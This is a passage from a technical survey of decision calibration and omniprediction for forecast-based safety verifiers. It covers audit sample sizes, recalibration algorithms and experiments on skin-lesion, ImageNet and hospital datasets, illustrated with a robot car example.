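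The losses determine which statistics are sufficient. For squared error and other even powers of the error up to p, the average of each power of the outcome up to p is enough. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and the loss changes only gradually with it, the probabilities of intervals of width ε are enough, and there are about 1/ε of them. If the loss is also convex in the outcome, roughly (1/ε)^(2/3) numbers are enough. For ε = 0.001, that is about 100 numbers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The reduction matters because the running time of the paper's algorithm grows exponentially with the number of statistics.

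A safety limit doesn't fit the last two classes, because its loss jumps at the limit. Suppose a specification allows the car to run up to one metre past the edge of the track. A plan that ends at 0.99 metres is acceptable and one that ends at 1.01 metres is a violation, so interval probabilities can mislead if an interval contains the limit. The verifier needs only the probability of exceeding one metre, however complicated the distribution of distances is. A specification with ten separately checked events needs ten such probabilities.

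Separate tests are no longer enough when one decision depends on several probabilities. Suppose a verifier multiplies the forecast chance of leaving the track by 19, adds three times the forecast chance of speeding, and accepts the plan if the total is below 1. It then accepts a plan with a 4% chance of leaving only if the chance of speeding is below 8%. The forecast chance of leaving can pass every threshold test applied to it alone and still be too low among the plans accepted because their forecast chance of speeding was small. Both forecasts have to be right on average over the set of plans that the combined rule accepts.

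When a forecast contains two or more probabilities, forecasts can no longer be ordered along a line, so the argument that reduces every loss to threshold tests doesn't apply. The simulation argument still applies. *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) draws simulated outcomes from the whole forecast distribution and proves that multicalibration still implies omniprediction when there are more than two possible outcomes. However, *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) includes a bound where the data required grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

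## How much data and computation each kind of calibration needs

Auditing a predictor means using samples to check whether its calibration error is below a tolerance. How much data this takes depends on which errors the audit must detect. Some audits take a few tens of thousands of test drives, and for others no finite number is enough.

Most lower bounds in this field concern auditing, because a constant forecast achieves calibration with very little data. The useful task is to find and correct calibration errors in a model that already separates safe plans from dangerous ones, without making it less accurate.

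### Forecasts with many outcomes

Zhao and colleagues point out that the data needed to audit full calibration grows in proportion to the number of different forecasts. If probabilities are rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 92,378 possible forecasts over ten outcomes and about 20 million over twenty. At 100 cases per forecast, auditing them all would take about 9 million cases for ten outcomes and 2 billion for twenty.

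Decision calibration for all losses with K actions avoids this growth. Zhao and colleagues explain why by restating decision calibration as a geometric condition in two steps.

The first step is to find, for a fixed decision rule, the loss function with the largest gap between predicted and true loss, relative to the size of the loss. The rule divides the forecasts into K groups, one for each action. Subtracting the outcomes from the forecasts and averaging gives each group a list of errors, with one entry per outcome. Since a loss function can assign any value to any outcome, the worst one assigns values in proportion to these errors. The relative gap is then the sum of the lengths of the K lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

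The second step uses the shape of the groups. Each action's expected loss is a linear function of the forecast probabilities, so two actions tie along a flat boundary. With three outcomes, the possible forecasts form a triangle, and a best response cuts it with straight lines. A predictor f is therefore decision calibrated with tolerance ε exactly when

Σ ‖ E[ (f(X) − Y) · 1[f(X) is in part a] ] ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the K parts a,

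for every division of the forecasts into K parts by flat boundaries. Y is a list with a 1 for the outcome that happened and a 0 for each of the others.

Flat boundaries require less data because they can divide the forecasts in far fewer ways. There are about a million ways to label 20 different forecasts "accept" or "reject". If each forecast occurs only once in the sample, some of those labellings will show a large error by chance. A straight line across the triangle can produce at most 382 of them, so chance errors are much less of a problem.

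Zhao and colleagues prove that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, N cases are enough to estimate the largest error to within about K^(3/2) · C / √N, where K is the number of actions and C is the number of outcomes. For a given tolerance, the number of cases required by this bound grows with the cube of the number of actions and the square of the number of outcomes. Going from ten outcomes to twenty therefore multiplies the required cases by 4, while the number of possible forecasts grows more than 200-fold.

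This condition still requires more than a single safety specification needs. Suppose the car's model confuses inside and outside for 200 of 1,000 plans, forecasting 60% / 30% / 10% where the truth is 60% / 10% / 30%, and is right about the rest. When a line separates those plans from the others, their errors averaged over all 1,000 plans are 0.04 and −0.04. These form a vector of length 0.057, so the model fails at any smaller tolerance, although its forecast chance of leaving the track is correct for every plan. If the model forecasts only that chance, each forecast is a single number, every boundary is a threshold, and the number of outcomes no longer matters.

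### Repairing a predictor

A division with a large error also shows how to correct the forecasts. The recalibration algorithm of Zhao and colleagues repeats three steps until no division has a total error above ε:

1. Find the division into K parts with the largest total error.
2. In each part, compute the average difference between outcomes and forecasts.
3. Add that difference to every forecast in the part, and adjust the result if it is no longer a valid probability.

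For example, suppose the car's model forecasts a 2% chance of leaving the track for 500 plans, 10% for 300 and 40% for 200. The expected numbers of departures are 10, 30 and 80, but the car leaves the track 18, 46 and 60 times. The worst threshold lies between 10% and 40%, with 24 more departures than forecast below it and 20 fewer above it. The algorithm therefore raises the forecasts for the 800 plans below the threshold by 3 percentage points and lowers those for the other 200 by 10.

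| | 500 plans | 300 plans | 200 plans | Largest total error, in departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 2% | 10% | 40% | 44 |
| After one round | 5% | 13% | 30% | 14 |
| After two rounds | 3.6% | 14.4% | 31.4% | 5.6 |
| True frequency | 3.6% | 15.3% | 30% | 0 |

If calibration had stopped after one round, a verifier that accepts only forecasts below 5% would have rejected every plan, including the 500 it should have accepted because their true risk was 3.6%.

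The algorithm always stops, because each round lowers the average squared error. Shifting a group by its average error lowers the group's average squared error by the square of the shift. As long as the total error is above ε, these reductions add up to at least ε²/K per round. The squared error can't fall below zero, so there can be at most about K/ε² rounds. For two actions and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 20,000 rounds, though the example needed only two to bring the error from 0.044 to 0.0056. Because the squared error falls, the repaired model is also at least as accurate as the original, up to sampling error.

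Finding the worst division takes the most computation. For a single event, a computer can sort the forecasts and try every threshold. With many outcomes and several actions, there are too many divisions to try. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace sharp divisions with soft ones, in which each forecast belongs partly to every group, so that gradient descent can improve a division in small steps. Soft divisions can approximate any sharp division as closely as needed, so a model that passes for all soft divisions also passes for all sharp ones. But gradient descent may stop at a division that isn't the worst and miss a larger error. The theorem assumes the search always finds the worst division, so the practical version has a weaker guarantee.

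### Nonlinear losses and smoothed responses

For nonlinear losses, the model has to forecast m features of the outcome, and for some families of losses m is very large or infinite. Tang and colleagues proved that if decision makers follow exact best responses, an audit needs at least on the order of √m cases.

The proof compares two worlds with m equally common forecasts. In the first, every outcome misses its forecast by a small fixed amount, and a new coin flip decides the direction each time. The forecasts are right on average, so the model is calibrated. In the second, a single coin flip per forecast decides the direction for every outcome with that forecast. A flat boundary can separate the forecasts that are too high from those that are too low, however the coins fall, so some decision maker gets a wrong estimate of its loss.

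The two worlds produce the same kind of data until some forecast occurs twice. As in the birthday problem, a repeat among a million equally common forecasts becomes more likely than not after about 1,200 cases. Collecting a few thousand cases would not be very difficult, but the bound rules out any audit when m is infinite.

Tang and colleagues remove the dependence on m by changing how decision makers respond. Decision makers take each action with probability proportional to e^(−β · predicted loss), instead of always taking the best one. A larger β brings this closer to the exact best response. Similar predicted losses then lead to similar behaviour, so there is no need to audit every possible boundary separately. Their recalibration method needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ cases, while their finite-sample adaptation of Zhao and colleagues' soft algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.01,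 the adapted algorithm needs 10,000 times as many cases, ignoring constants.

An audit can need a very large number of cases even when that number doesn't depend on m. Smoothing can increase the loss by as much as (ln K + 1)/β when losses lie between 0 and 1. Keeping this increase below 0.01 for two actions requires a β of about 170. The number of cases an audit needs grows with K²β⁴/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is more than 30 trillion cases, even if every other factor in the formula is 1.

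Smoothing also works poorly for a safety check. If the car's losses are scaled to a maximum of 1 and β = 170, a verifier with a 5% risk limit would accept about 14% of plans with a forecast risk of 6%. A controller could then resubmit a rejected plan until it passed. A verifier that forecasts the specification event directly does not need smoothing, because with only two outcomes every loss is linear in the event's probability.

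### Omniprediction at nearly the price of one loss

Finding a rule within ε of the best for one loss takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. Okoroafor and colleagues report that the 2023 omniprediction method based on calibration and multiaccuracy took on the order of 1/ε¹⁰. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10 billion cases instead of 100. Their own method reduces the number of cases for omniprediction to nearly the number for a single loss.

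Part of the saving comes from replacing full calibration with threshold tests, but that alone is not enough. The rest comes from treating training as a game that the forecaster plays against the data, one case at a time:

1. Every test has a weight. There is a test for each threshold and one for each pair of a loss and a comparison rule, and each test comes in two versions, for errors in either direction. Tests that the forecasts have been failing gain weight.
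2. For the next case, the algorithm adds up the weighted tests to get a score f(p) for each possible forecast p. The weighted error will be f(p) · (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not.
3. The algorithm finds two neighbouring forecasts between which the score changes sign, and picks one of them at random. With the right probabilities, the expected error nearly cancels whatever the outcome turns out to be.

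After T cases, the average error is on the order of √(ln(M · T) / T), where M is the number of pairs of losses and comparison rules. With a million cases, this is about 0.0046 for a thousand pairs and 0.0053 for a million pairs, so adding losses requires little extra data.

Keeping a weight for every pair would take too much computing time when the comparison class is very large. For this case, Okoroafor and colleagues give a version that repeatedly calls a procedure that finds the rule that best fits a dataset. The version is fast only if that procedure is fast. It also produces a random mixture of predictors, which a verifier should avoid.

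### Errors that no audit can find

Forecasting a single event avoids the difficulties of forecasting many outcomes, but the two best-known measures of its calibration still can't be audited when forecasts vary continuously. For example, two models might give forecasts that are all close to 4%, with no two exactly alike. In the first model, the car's chance of leaving the track always equals the forecast. In the second, the car is certain to leave the track for some exact forecasts, such as 4.0173%, and certain to stay on it for others, such as 4.0174%. The plans for which it leaves make up 4% of the total and are scattered evenly among the forecasts.

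The expected calibration error is 0 for the first model and about 0.077 for the second. The calibration decision loss also differs, because anyone who knew the pattern in the second model could reject exactly the plans that end badly. But test data from the two models look the same, since no exact forecast comes up twice. In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that auditing the calibration decision loss takes at least on the order of √k cases when the model has k different forecasts. If the forecasts vary continuously, no finite number of cases is enough.

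Simply computing the loss on a sample can overestimate the true loss, however large the sample is. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, remapping each forecast to its own outcome, 0 or 1, reduces the squared error by at least 1/9. The loss measured on the sample is therefore always at least 1/9, although the true value is 0.

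A verifier with a 5% limit doesn't need to tell the two 4% models apart, because in both cases it accepts every plan and 4% of the accepted plans leave the track. The difference would matter only to someone who could discover the pattern and exploit it.

### Restricting the remappings

Audits become possible when they look only for gains from a restricted family of remappings. Each remapping divides the forecasts into those it sends to at least 50% and those it sends below 50%. Let d be the size of the largest set of forecasts that the family can divide in every possible way (the VC dimension of the divisions). Gopalan and colleagues show that an audit then needs at most on the order of d · ln(1/ε)/ε² cases and at least √d.

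| Remappings allowed | d | d · ln(1/ε)/ε² for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing ones | 1 | 46,000 |
| Ones that exceed any level on at most three separate intervals | 6 | 276,000 |
| Ones that never change faster than the forecast | infinite | no finite number |
| All | infinite | no finite number |

For increasing remappings, d is 1 because they can't move the lower of two forecasts above 50% and the higher one below it. In the third row, the audit is impossible even though the remappings are gentle. A gentle remapping can alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%, and a verifier with a 50% limit turns those tiny changes into opposite verdicts. The audit becomes possible if the losses must also change gradually with the forecast, but this exception doesn't help the verifier because its loss jumps at the safety limit.

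Gopalan and colleagues also prove that two common recalibration methods leave every decision maker with a proper loss little to gain from such remappings. One of them, the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, sorts the cases by forecast, replaces each forecast with the observed frequency of the outcome, and merges neighbouring groups until the frequencies never decrease as the forecast rises. With enough data, the recalibrated forecasts do about as well as any increasing remapping of the original ones, for all proper losses at once.

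In the earlier example where the 2% plans leave the track 10 times, the 10% plans 105 times and the 40% plans 5 times, the frequencies are 2%, 35% and 2.5%. The algorithm therefore merges the last two groups and forecasts 22% for both, and a verifier with a 5% limit still has a loss of 580. Uniform-mass binning sorts the cases into bins of roughly equal size and forecasts each bin's frequency. It also protects against remappings that go up and down a limited number of times. With enough bins, it keeps the three groups separate, so the verifier accepts the plans now forecast at 2% and 2.5% and its loss falls to 480.

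### Rounding the forecasts

Another way to avoid the impossibility is to round each forecast before using it. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* lets decision makers do this before they choose the best response, so that many cases share each rounded value. The simplest version rounds to multiples of 1/m and measures the expected calibration error of the result. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and estimating the outcome frequencies adds about √(m/T) for T cases. With a million cases, m = 100 is the best compromise, with each error about 0.01.

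The paper's own measure, the soft-binned calibration decision loss, improves on this. It randomly rounds each forecast up or down, keeping the average the same, and then measures the decision loss of the rounded forecasts. For a given limit, an error in a bin's estimated frequency matters only if it puts the bin on the wrong side of the limit. If the model is calibrated, this can happen only in the few bins near the limit. The measure can therefore use finer bins, and it chooses their number by balancing the rounding error against the measured loss.

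| Measure | What a low value rules out | Data needed to halve the estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | any gain from remapping | no amount is enough |
| Cutoff calibration error | gains from increasing remappings | 4 times as much |
| Binned calibration error | any gain, if users round the forecasts | 8 times as much |
| Soft-binned decision loss | any gain, if users round the forecasts | slightly more than 4 times as much |

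The paper proves that no measure with this full protection can have an estimation error that shrinks faster than 1/√T, where T is the number of cases. The new measure's error is within a factor of ln T of that limit. But with a million cases, ln T/√T is about 0.014, which is no better than binning. If constants are ignored, the new measure has a lower error than binning only above about 24 million cases, so for smaller samples the comparison depends on constants that the theory doesn't specify.

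A verifier has less to gain from the new measure than other decision makers because it has only two actions. The cutoff error already limits the gain from swapping one action for another, up to a factor that grows with the number of actions. Rounding can also change verdicts near the limit. If the measure is 0.01, the recommended rounding is to multiples of 1/128. A forecast of 5.2% is then rounded down to 4.7% about a third of the time, and a verifier with a 5% limit accepts the plan. If forecasts were always rounded down, the verifier would accept it every time.

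### Smooth calibration and added noise

Smooth calibration uses only weight functions that change gradually with the forecast. Estimating the smooth calibration error for a single event takes little data and computation, and the error is small whenever moving the forecasts slightly would make the model calibrated. But smooth calibration alone does not protect decisions that depend on which side of a sharp limit the forecast falls. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* with a model whose forecasts are all close to 50% but always on the wrong side of it.

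The same can happen at a 5% limit. Suppose the model forecasts 4.9% for 500 plans and 5.1% for another 500. The car leaves the track 50 times in the first group and never in the second. Moving every forecast to 5% would make the model calibrated, so the smooth calibration error is only about 0.00005. But the verifier accepts only the first group, where the car leaves the track on 10% of plans. A threshold test at 5% detects this fault easily, with an error of 0.0255.

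The paper's remedy is to add random noise to each forecast before acting on it. If the noise is uniform between −σ and σ, no remapping of the noisy forecasts can reduce the loss by more than about σ + s/σ, where s is the smooth calibration error. With noise of up to one percentage point, the verifier in the example accepts 55% of the first group and 45% of the second, and the risk among accepted plans falls from 10% to 5.5%. The noise only spreads the error over both groups, whereas someone who knew about the fault and had the exact forecasts could accept only the second group and have no departures.

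The best choice of σ is about √s, which makes the guarantee about 2√s, so halving the guarantee takes 16 times as much data. The number of cases needed to estimate smooth calibration also grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, as Gopalan and colleagues note, so estimating it is practical only when there are few outcomes.

### Sample sizes for a verifier

Most of these bounds leave out constants, so they don't tell an engineer how many test drives to plan. For a single acceptance test, Hoeffding's inequality gives an actual number. If independent measurements all lie in a range of width w, their average is within e of the true mean with confidence 1 − δ once there are

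n = w² · ln(2/δ) / (2e²)

of them. The acceptance test averages Z − p over all cases and counts rejected ones as 0, so each measurement lies between −1 and 1 and w is 2. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, n is about 73,800.

Two facts about the test reduce n to about 16,500. First, with a 5% limit, no accepted forecast exceeds 0.05, so no measurement is below −0.05 and w is only 1.05. Second, only overconfidence matters, so ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ).

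Running many tests on the same data requires relatively few extra cases. For a hundred tests that must all be accurate to within 0.01, the basic formula gives about 166,000 cases, compared with 73,800 for one test. Tightening the tolerance increases the number much more. If a verifier accepts a fifth of all plans, the acceptance bound limits the added risk to 5 percentage points at a tolerance of 0.01. Limiting it to 1 percentage point requires a tolerance of 0.002, which takes 25 times as many cases, or about 1.8 million for one test.

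Engineers who care about only one verifier with one fixed limit can skip the forecasts and count violations among accepted plans. If the violation rate is v, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent plans is (1 − v)ⁿ. Once this chance is below 5%, observing no violations in n plans shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below v.

| Violation rate to rule out | Accepted plans needed, with no violation |
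|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | about 3 million |

At a 5% limit, counting how often cars leave the track needs much less data than a calibration test, even if a few do leave it. With four departures in 200 accepted plans, the engineers can still conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. But they lose flexibility, because the count covers only the limit they tested.

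A limit of one in a million requires three million accepted plans with no departures, which is about 173 days of continuous driving at five seconds per plan. If the verifier accepts only a fifth of the plans, the engineers have to generate 15 million. A single departure raises the number of accepted plans needed to about 4.7 million. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical at this scale. Each measurement is now 0 or 1, so w is 1, and estimating the rate to within one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion cases, because the formula doesn't account for how rarely the measurements differ from zero.

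Calibrating forecasts of small risks still takes many observations. If a model forecasts a risk of one in ten million when the true risk is one in a million, the first 500,000 plans accepted will more likely than not produce no violations. If the world model only has to predict one event, the number of possible outcomes no longer matters, but engineers still have to observe enough violations, or enough plans without any, to tell one small probability from another.

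## Experiments on classification and regression

Theorems on sample sizes must hold for the worst possible data, and real data may be much easier. Experiments can show how inaccurately ordinary models predict the losses from decisions, and how much recalibration helps. Most published tests use standard datasets of labelled photographs, patient records and house prices.

### Skin lesions and ImageNet

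Zhao and colleagues ran the first tests of decision calibration on HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories. They used about three quarters of the photographs to train a neural network, 15% to recalibrate it and 10% to measure the result. The network classified lesions correctly about 90% of the time.

In one test, a hospital chooses whether to treat a lesion. The loss is high for leaving a malignant lesion untreated and moderate for treating a benign one. The true loss was generally much higher than the loss predicted from the network's probabilities, but after recalibration the two almost matched.

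To cover more decisions, they generated 500 random loss functions with three actions each, drawing the loss for every pair of action and diagnosis from a normal distribution. For each function, they measured the gap between the predicted and true average loss of the best response, relative to the size of the loss function. The average and largest gaps both shrank as the recalibration algorithm ran, and it converged in about five steps. These gains came on top of temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme by one common factor. They were larger than the gains from Dirichlet calibration, which fits a formula with many more parameters to the whole list of probabilities.

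The decisions improved only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.40% on average and the squared error fell by 0.010. The hospital would mainly gain a more accurate estimate of its losses.

The theory predicts the direction of these changes, but its bounds are very loose. For three actions and a tolerance of 0.05, they allow up to about 1,200 steps. The algorithm needed far fewer, partly because the network's predictions needed little correction. Removing a total error of ε lowers the squared error by at least ε²/3. If the squared error also fell by about 0.010 on the recalibration photographs, the five errors removed were typically no larger than 0.08.

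The bound on sampling error is even looser. Ignoring constants, it is K^(3/2) · C / √N, which comes to 0.94 with three actions (K), seven categories (C) and about 1,500 recalibration photographs (N). The error can never exceed 1.41, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at this sample size. The evidence that the correction carries over to new photographs therefore comes from the experiment.

Zhao and colleagues then tested their algorithm on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using networks that others had already tuned for it. They recalibrated on 40,000 photographs and tested on 10,000. As they raised the number of classes from 10 to 1,000, the algorithm needed more steps and overfitted the recalibration photographs more easily. With 1,000 classes it still narrowed the loss gap, but by less. Accuracy rose by 0.30% on average and the squared error fell by 0.00173.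 Dirichlet calibration helped with ten classes, but with 1,000 its loss gap was too large to fit on the chart.

This pattern agrees with the sampling bound. With 1,000 classes, there are only 40 recalibration photographs per class, and the bound is 26, far above the largest possible error. On the skin photographs, overfitting also began sooner with five actions than with three, as the bound suggests.

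The recalibration and test photographs come from the same collection, so these tests show that loss estimates improve on new cases of the same kind. A verifier faces harder conditions, including safety limits that are usually lower than those implied by random losses. If neither of two actions is always better, and their losses with and without an event all come from the same normal distribution, the risk at which the two actions have equal expected loss is below 5% only about 3% of the time, and below 0.1% about once in 1,600 draws. An average over 500 such losses is therefore weak evidence about a limit of one in a thousand.

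Another difference is that the hospital's actions don't change the diagnosis in a photograph, and nobody searched the collection for the lesions with the lowest forecast risk. A controller does search in this way when it proposes the plan with the lowest forecast risk, and the earlier example of the icy bend showed that a calibrated forecast can then be too low. Each photograph is also a separate case, whereas an early mistake in five seconds of driving changes what the camera records next.

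### Cautious policies for regression models

A decision maker who doubts a forecast can also act more cautiously without changing the model. Kiyani and colleagues tested this with their robust policy, which has the best worst case among all rules that use the forecast. They trained small neural networks to predict the daily number of riders in a bike-sharing scheme and the median house value in Californian districts, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. They used 60% of the data for training, 20% to compute the robust policy and 20% for testing.

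For an outcome y, the utility of action a is 0.9 · a · y minus a cost that rises with a. In the bike test, a is a staffing level of 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2, with costs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. In the housing test, a is an investment level of 0.60, 0.75 or 0.90, with costs of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20. Moving from 0.75 to 0.90 raises the cost by 0.15 and the return by at most 0.135, so the highest investment level is never the best choice and the housing test is effectively a choice between two actions.

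The robust policy relies only on self-orthogonality, a guarantee that training on squared error provides without any extra step. To simulate a change in conditions, Kiyani and colleagues altered the test outcomes in two ways, one to hurt the best response as much as possible and the other to do the same to the robust policy. Both alterations kept the forecast errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

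| Test outcomes | Bikes: best response | Bikes: robust | Houses: best response | Houses: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Altered to hurt the robust policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |
| Altered to hurt the best response | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

The results are in the order the theory predicts. The robust policy does better in the worst case on both datasets (0.410 against 0.393, and 0.164 against 0.155), and the best response does better when nothing has changed. But the differences are small, and the paper gives no error bars.

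Caution loses 0.011 on the unaltered bike data and gains 0.019 under the alteration most harmful to the best response. It therefore improves the average result only if an alteration that harmful happens more than 37% of the time. For the housing data, the threshold is 45%.

Most of the damage also remains under either policy, because self-orthogonality is a weak guarantee. On the bike data, the worst alteration lowers the best response's utility by 0.081, and switching to the robust policy recovers less than a quarter of that. The experiment doesn't include forecasts that pass one test per action, for which the best response is itself a robust policy by the minimax theorem.

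### Utility calibration

Averaging the error over all decisions, as the loss gap does, can hide errors that cancel between cases with high and low stakes. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, proposed a stricter measure that is still easy to estimate. Let u(p, y) be the utility, between −1 and 1, that a user gets after acting on the forecast p when the outcome is y. The utility that the user expects in situation x is

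v(x) = Σ f(x)(y) · u(f(x), y), summed over outcomes y.

The utility calibration error is the largest value, over all intervals I, of

| E[ (u(f(X), Y) − v(X)) · 1[v(X) is in I] ] |.

The measure compares the utility the user expected with the utility the user got, over all cases where the expected utility falls within some range. Each case contributes only one expected utility and one real one, however many classes the model has.

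For a verifier, the natural choice is a "utility" that is 1 if the specification event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected utility is then the forecast risk, and the measure becomes the cutoff calibration error of Rossellini and colleagues. If this error is at most e, the acceptance bound holds with tolerance e at every limit, because the accepted plans form one of the intervals.

Using the verifier's loss as the utility would be a mistake. With the 5% limit, an accepted plan with a forecast risk of 4% has an expected loss of 19 × 0.04 = 0.76, and so does a rejected plan with a forecast risk of 24%. (Dividing the losses by 19 to fit the required range doesn't change the comparison.) Suppose such plans are equally common, and their true risks are 5% and 43%. The average loss is then 0.19 higher than predicted for the accepted plans and 0.19 lower for the rejected ones. These errors cancel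 in every interval, so the model passes even though it underestimates the risk of the plans that the verifier accepts.

Hegazy and colleagues tested several recalibration methods on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a type of neural network. They used 70% of the validation images to recalibrate and 30% to test, and averaged the results over ten random splits. Their own method, patching, repeatedly finds the utility and interval with the largest error and shifts the forecasts there, similar to the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues. The last column of the table gives the largest error over two families of utilities. The utility is 1 if the true class is a particular class in the first family, or if it is among the K classes with the highest forecasts in the second.

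| Recalibration method | Squared error | Error for the top class, in 15 bins | Largest utility calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.228 | 0.032 | 0.054 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.216 | 0.021 | 0.045 |
| Vector scaling | 0.227 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.213 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Patching | 0.216 | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Patching had the lowest utility calibration error, which is unsurprising because it was the only method designed to reduce it. Patching also did best on the binned measure, but Chatterjee and Barber (2026) show in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that binned estimates can fail to detect miscalibration. Isotonic regression and vector scaling slightly increased the squared error.

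Finding the worst case takes too much computation for larger families of utilities, so Hegazy and colleagues drew 1,500 utilities at random from each of two families and plotted the distribution of their errors. In the first family, the utility depends on how highly the model ranked the true class, while in the second, each class has a fixed payoff. Vector scaling was the best method for the first family and the worst for the second. In several further tests on other images and on questions from Yahoo Answers, recalibration increased the errors for the sampled utilities.

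A specification event belongs to the family with fixed payoffs. Its payoff is 1 for each outcome that violates the specification and 0 for the rest. Random payoffs over 1,000 classes rarely have this pattern, so a low error on the sampled utilities is weak evidence of a low error on a particular event. Since the ranking of methods changes with the utility, engineers need to measure the error on the event itself.

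The theoretical guarantee for this measurement does not depend on the number of classes. With n test cases and confidence 1 − δ, the estimate is within

16/√n + 4 · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

of the true error for one utility. For the 15,000 test photographs and 95% confidence, this is 0.17, which is more than the error of the uncalibrated model. The results varied far less than that between splits: two standard errors came to about 0.002 at most, though the splits share photographs, so this understates the uncertainty. To guarantee an accuracy of 0.01, the formula requires about 4.4 million cases, compared with about 16,500 for a single acceptance test at a 5% limit. Part of the difference comes from covering every interval at once, and part from loose constants.

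### Errors that cancel between branches

Errors can also cancel within a single forecast. Futami, Huang and Takeuchi (2026), in *Hierarchical Utility Calibration for Structured Multiclass Decisions*, studied outcomes that form a tree, such as diseases grouped by cause and then by severity. They proved that the error in the expected utility is the sum of one contribution from each branching point. Their example has four final outcomes, with contributions of +0.1 at the top of the tree, −0.1 in the left branch and 0 in the right branch. These errors sum to zero, so utility calibration does not detect them.

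The robot car can produce the same numbers. The tree first separates plans that leave the track from plans that stay on it. Cars that leave either hit a barrier or stop in gravel, and cars that stay end up either in the middle of the track or near its edge. The specification event is hitting the barrier. Suppose 1,000 plans share one forecast:

| Outcome | Forecast | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the track | 400 | 600 |
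| Leaves and hits the barrier | 200 | 200 |
| Leaves and stops in gravel | 200 | 400 |

There are 200 more departures than forecast. The model predicts that half of all departures end at the barrier, so the top of the tree contributes 100 extra hits, or +0.1 per plan. At that rate, the 600 real departures would produce 300 hits, but only 200 happen, so the left branch contributes −0.1. The right branch contributes nothing because neither of its outcomes involves the barrier.

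The hidden errors don't affect a verifier that checks only for barrier hits, since its forecast of 20% is correct. They matter to someone who also cares about departures or wants to repair the model. An engineer who corrected only the number of departures would raise the forecast of barrier hits from the correct 20% to 30%.

For every interval of expected utility, hierarchical utility calibration computes the average contribution of each branching point separately, and the error is the largest of these averages in absolute value. A branching point doesn't count if the expected utility is the same whichever branch the outcome takes. The ordinary utility calibration error is at most the hierarchical error times the number of branching points that count. Futami and colleagues also give a repair algorithm, HUC-Boost, which finds a branching point with too large an error and adjusts only the probabilities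 there. They compare it with UC-Boost, their name for a repair in the style of Hegazy and colleagues, which adjusts all the outcome probabilities together.

The first experiment used artificial data with eight outcomes and between 250 and a million calibration labels. As the number of labels grew, UC-Boost and HUC-Boost reduced the ordinary error by similar amounts. The hierarchical error also fell with HUC-Boost but remained after UC-Boost.

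The results on real data are less clear. SUPPORT2 contains records of seriously ill hospital patients, iNaturalist photographs of species, and MASSIVE requests to a voice assistant. The table averages the SUPPORT2 and iNaturalist results over six types of classifier and five random splits. The MASSIVE results use one type of classifier.

| Data | Recalibration | Ordinary error | Hierarchical error |
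|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORT2 | None | 0.167 | 0.148 |
| | UC-Boost | 0.039 | 0.050 |
| | HUC-Boost | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| | Dirichlet calibration | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| iNaturalist | None | 0.272 | 0.125 |
| | UC-Boost | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| | HUC-Boost | 0.075 | 0.035 |
| | Dirichlet calibration | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| MASSIVE | None | 0.138 | 0.119 |
| | UC-Boost | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| | HUC-Boost | 0.030 | 0.017 |
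| | Dirichlet calibration | 0.071 | 0.051 |

Both algorithms greatly reduce both errors, but HUC-Boost has a clear advantage over UC-Boost only on the hierarchical error for SUPPORT2. That advantage comes mainly from two weak classifiers, naive Bayes and a decision tree. Naive Bayes predicted the right outcome for only 7% of patients before recalibration. Its hierarchical error was 0.110 after UC-Boost and 0.042 after HUC-Boost, while the decision tree's was 0.067 and 0.044. Averaged over the other four classifiers, the two algorithms differ by less than 0.001. Dirichlet calibration, which ignores the hierarchy, did as well as HUC-Boost on these patients.

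On iNaturalist and MASSIVE, HUC-Boost left a larger ordinary error than UC-Boost, and the ordinary error is the relevant one for a verifier with one specification event. Each algorithm also lowered accuracy on iNaturalist from 48.9% to about 46%, whereas accuracy had risen slightly in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. On SUPPORT2 and iNaturalist, HUC-Boost worked better after temperature scaling than alone. On iNaturalist, the combination lowered the ordinary error to 0.047 and the hierarchical error to 0.029.

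The test sets are small, so part of the remaining error may be chance. Even a perfectly calibrated model would not score zero, because the score is the largest error over all intervals. For one utility, the expected score of such a model is about 1.6 · s / √n, where s is the typical size of the difference between real and expected utility and n is the number of test examples. With s = 0.4 and the 999 test patients in SUPPORT2, that is 0.02, and taking the largest error over nine utilities and up to ten groups of patients can only raise it. The measured errors of about 0.035 are not far above this level. Reducing the chance error for a single utility to 0.002, the tolerance in the earlier example with a 1% limit, would take about 100,000 patients.

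## Experiments with learned dynamics models and controllers

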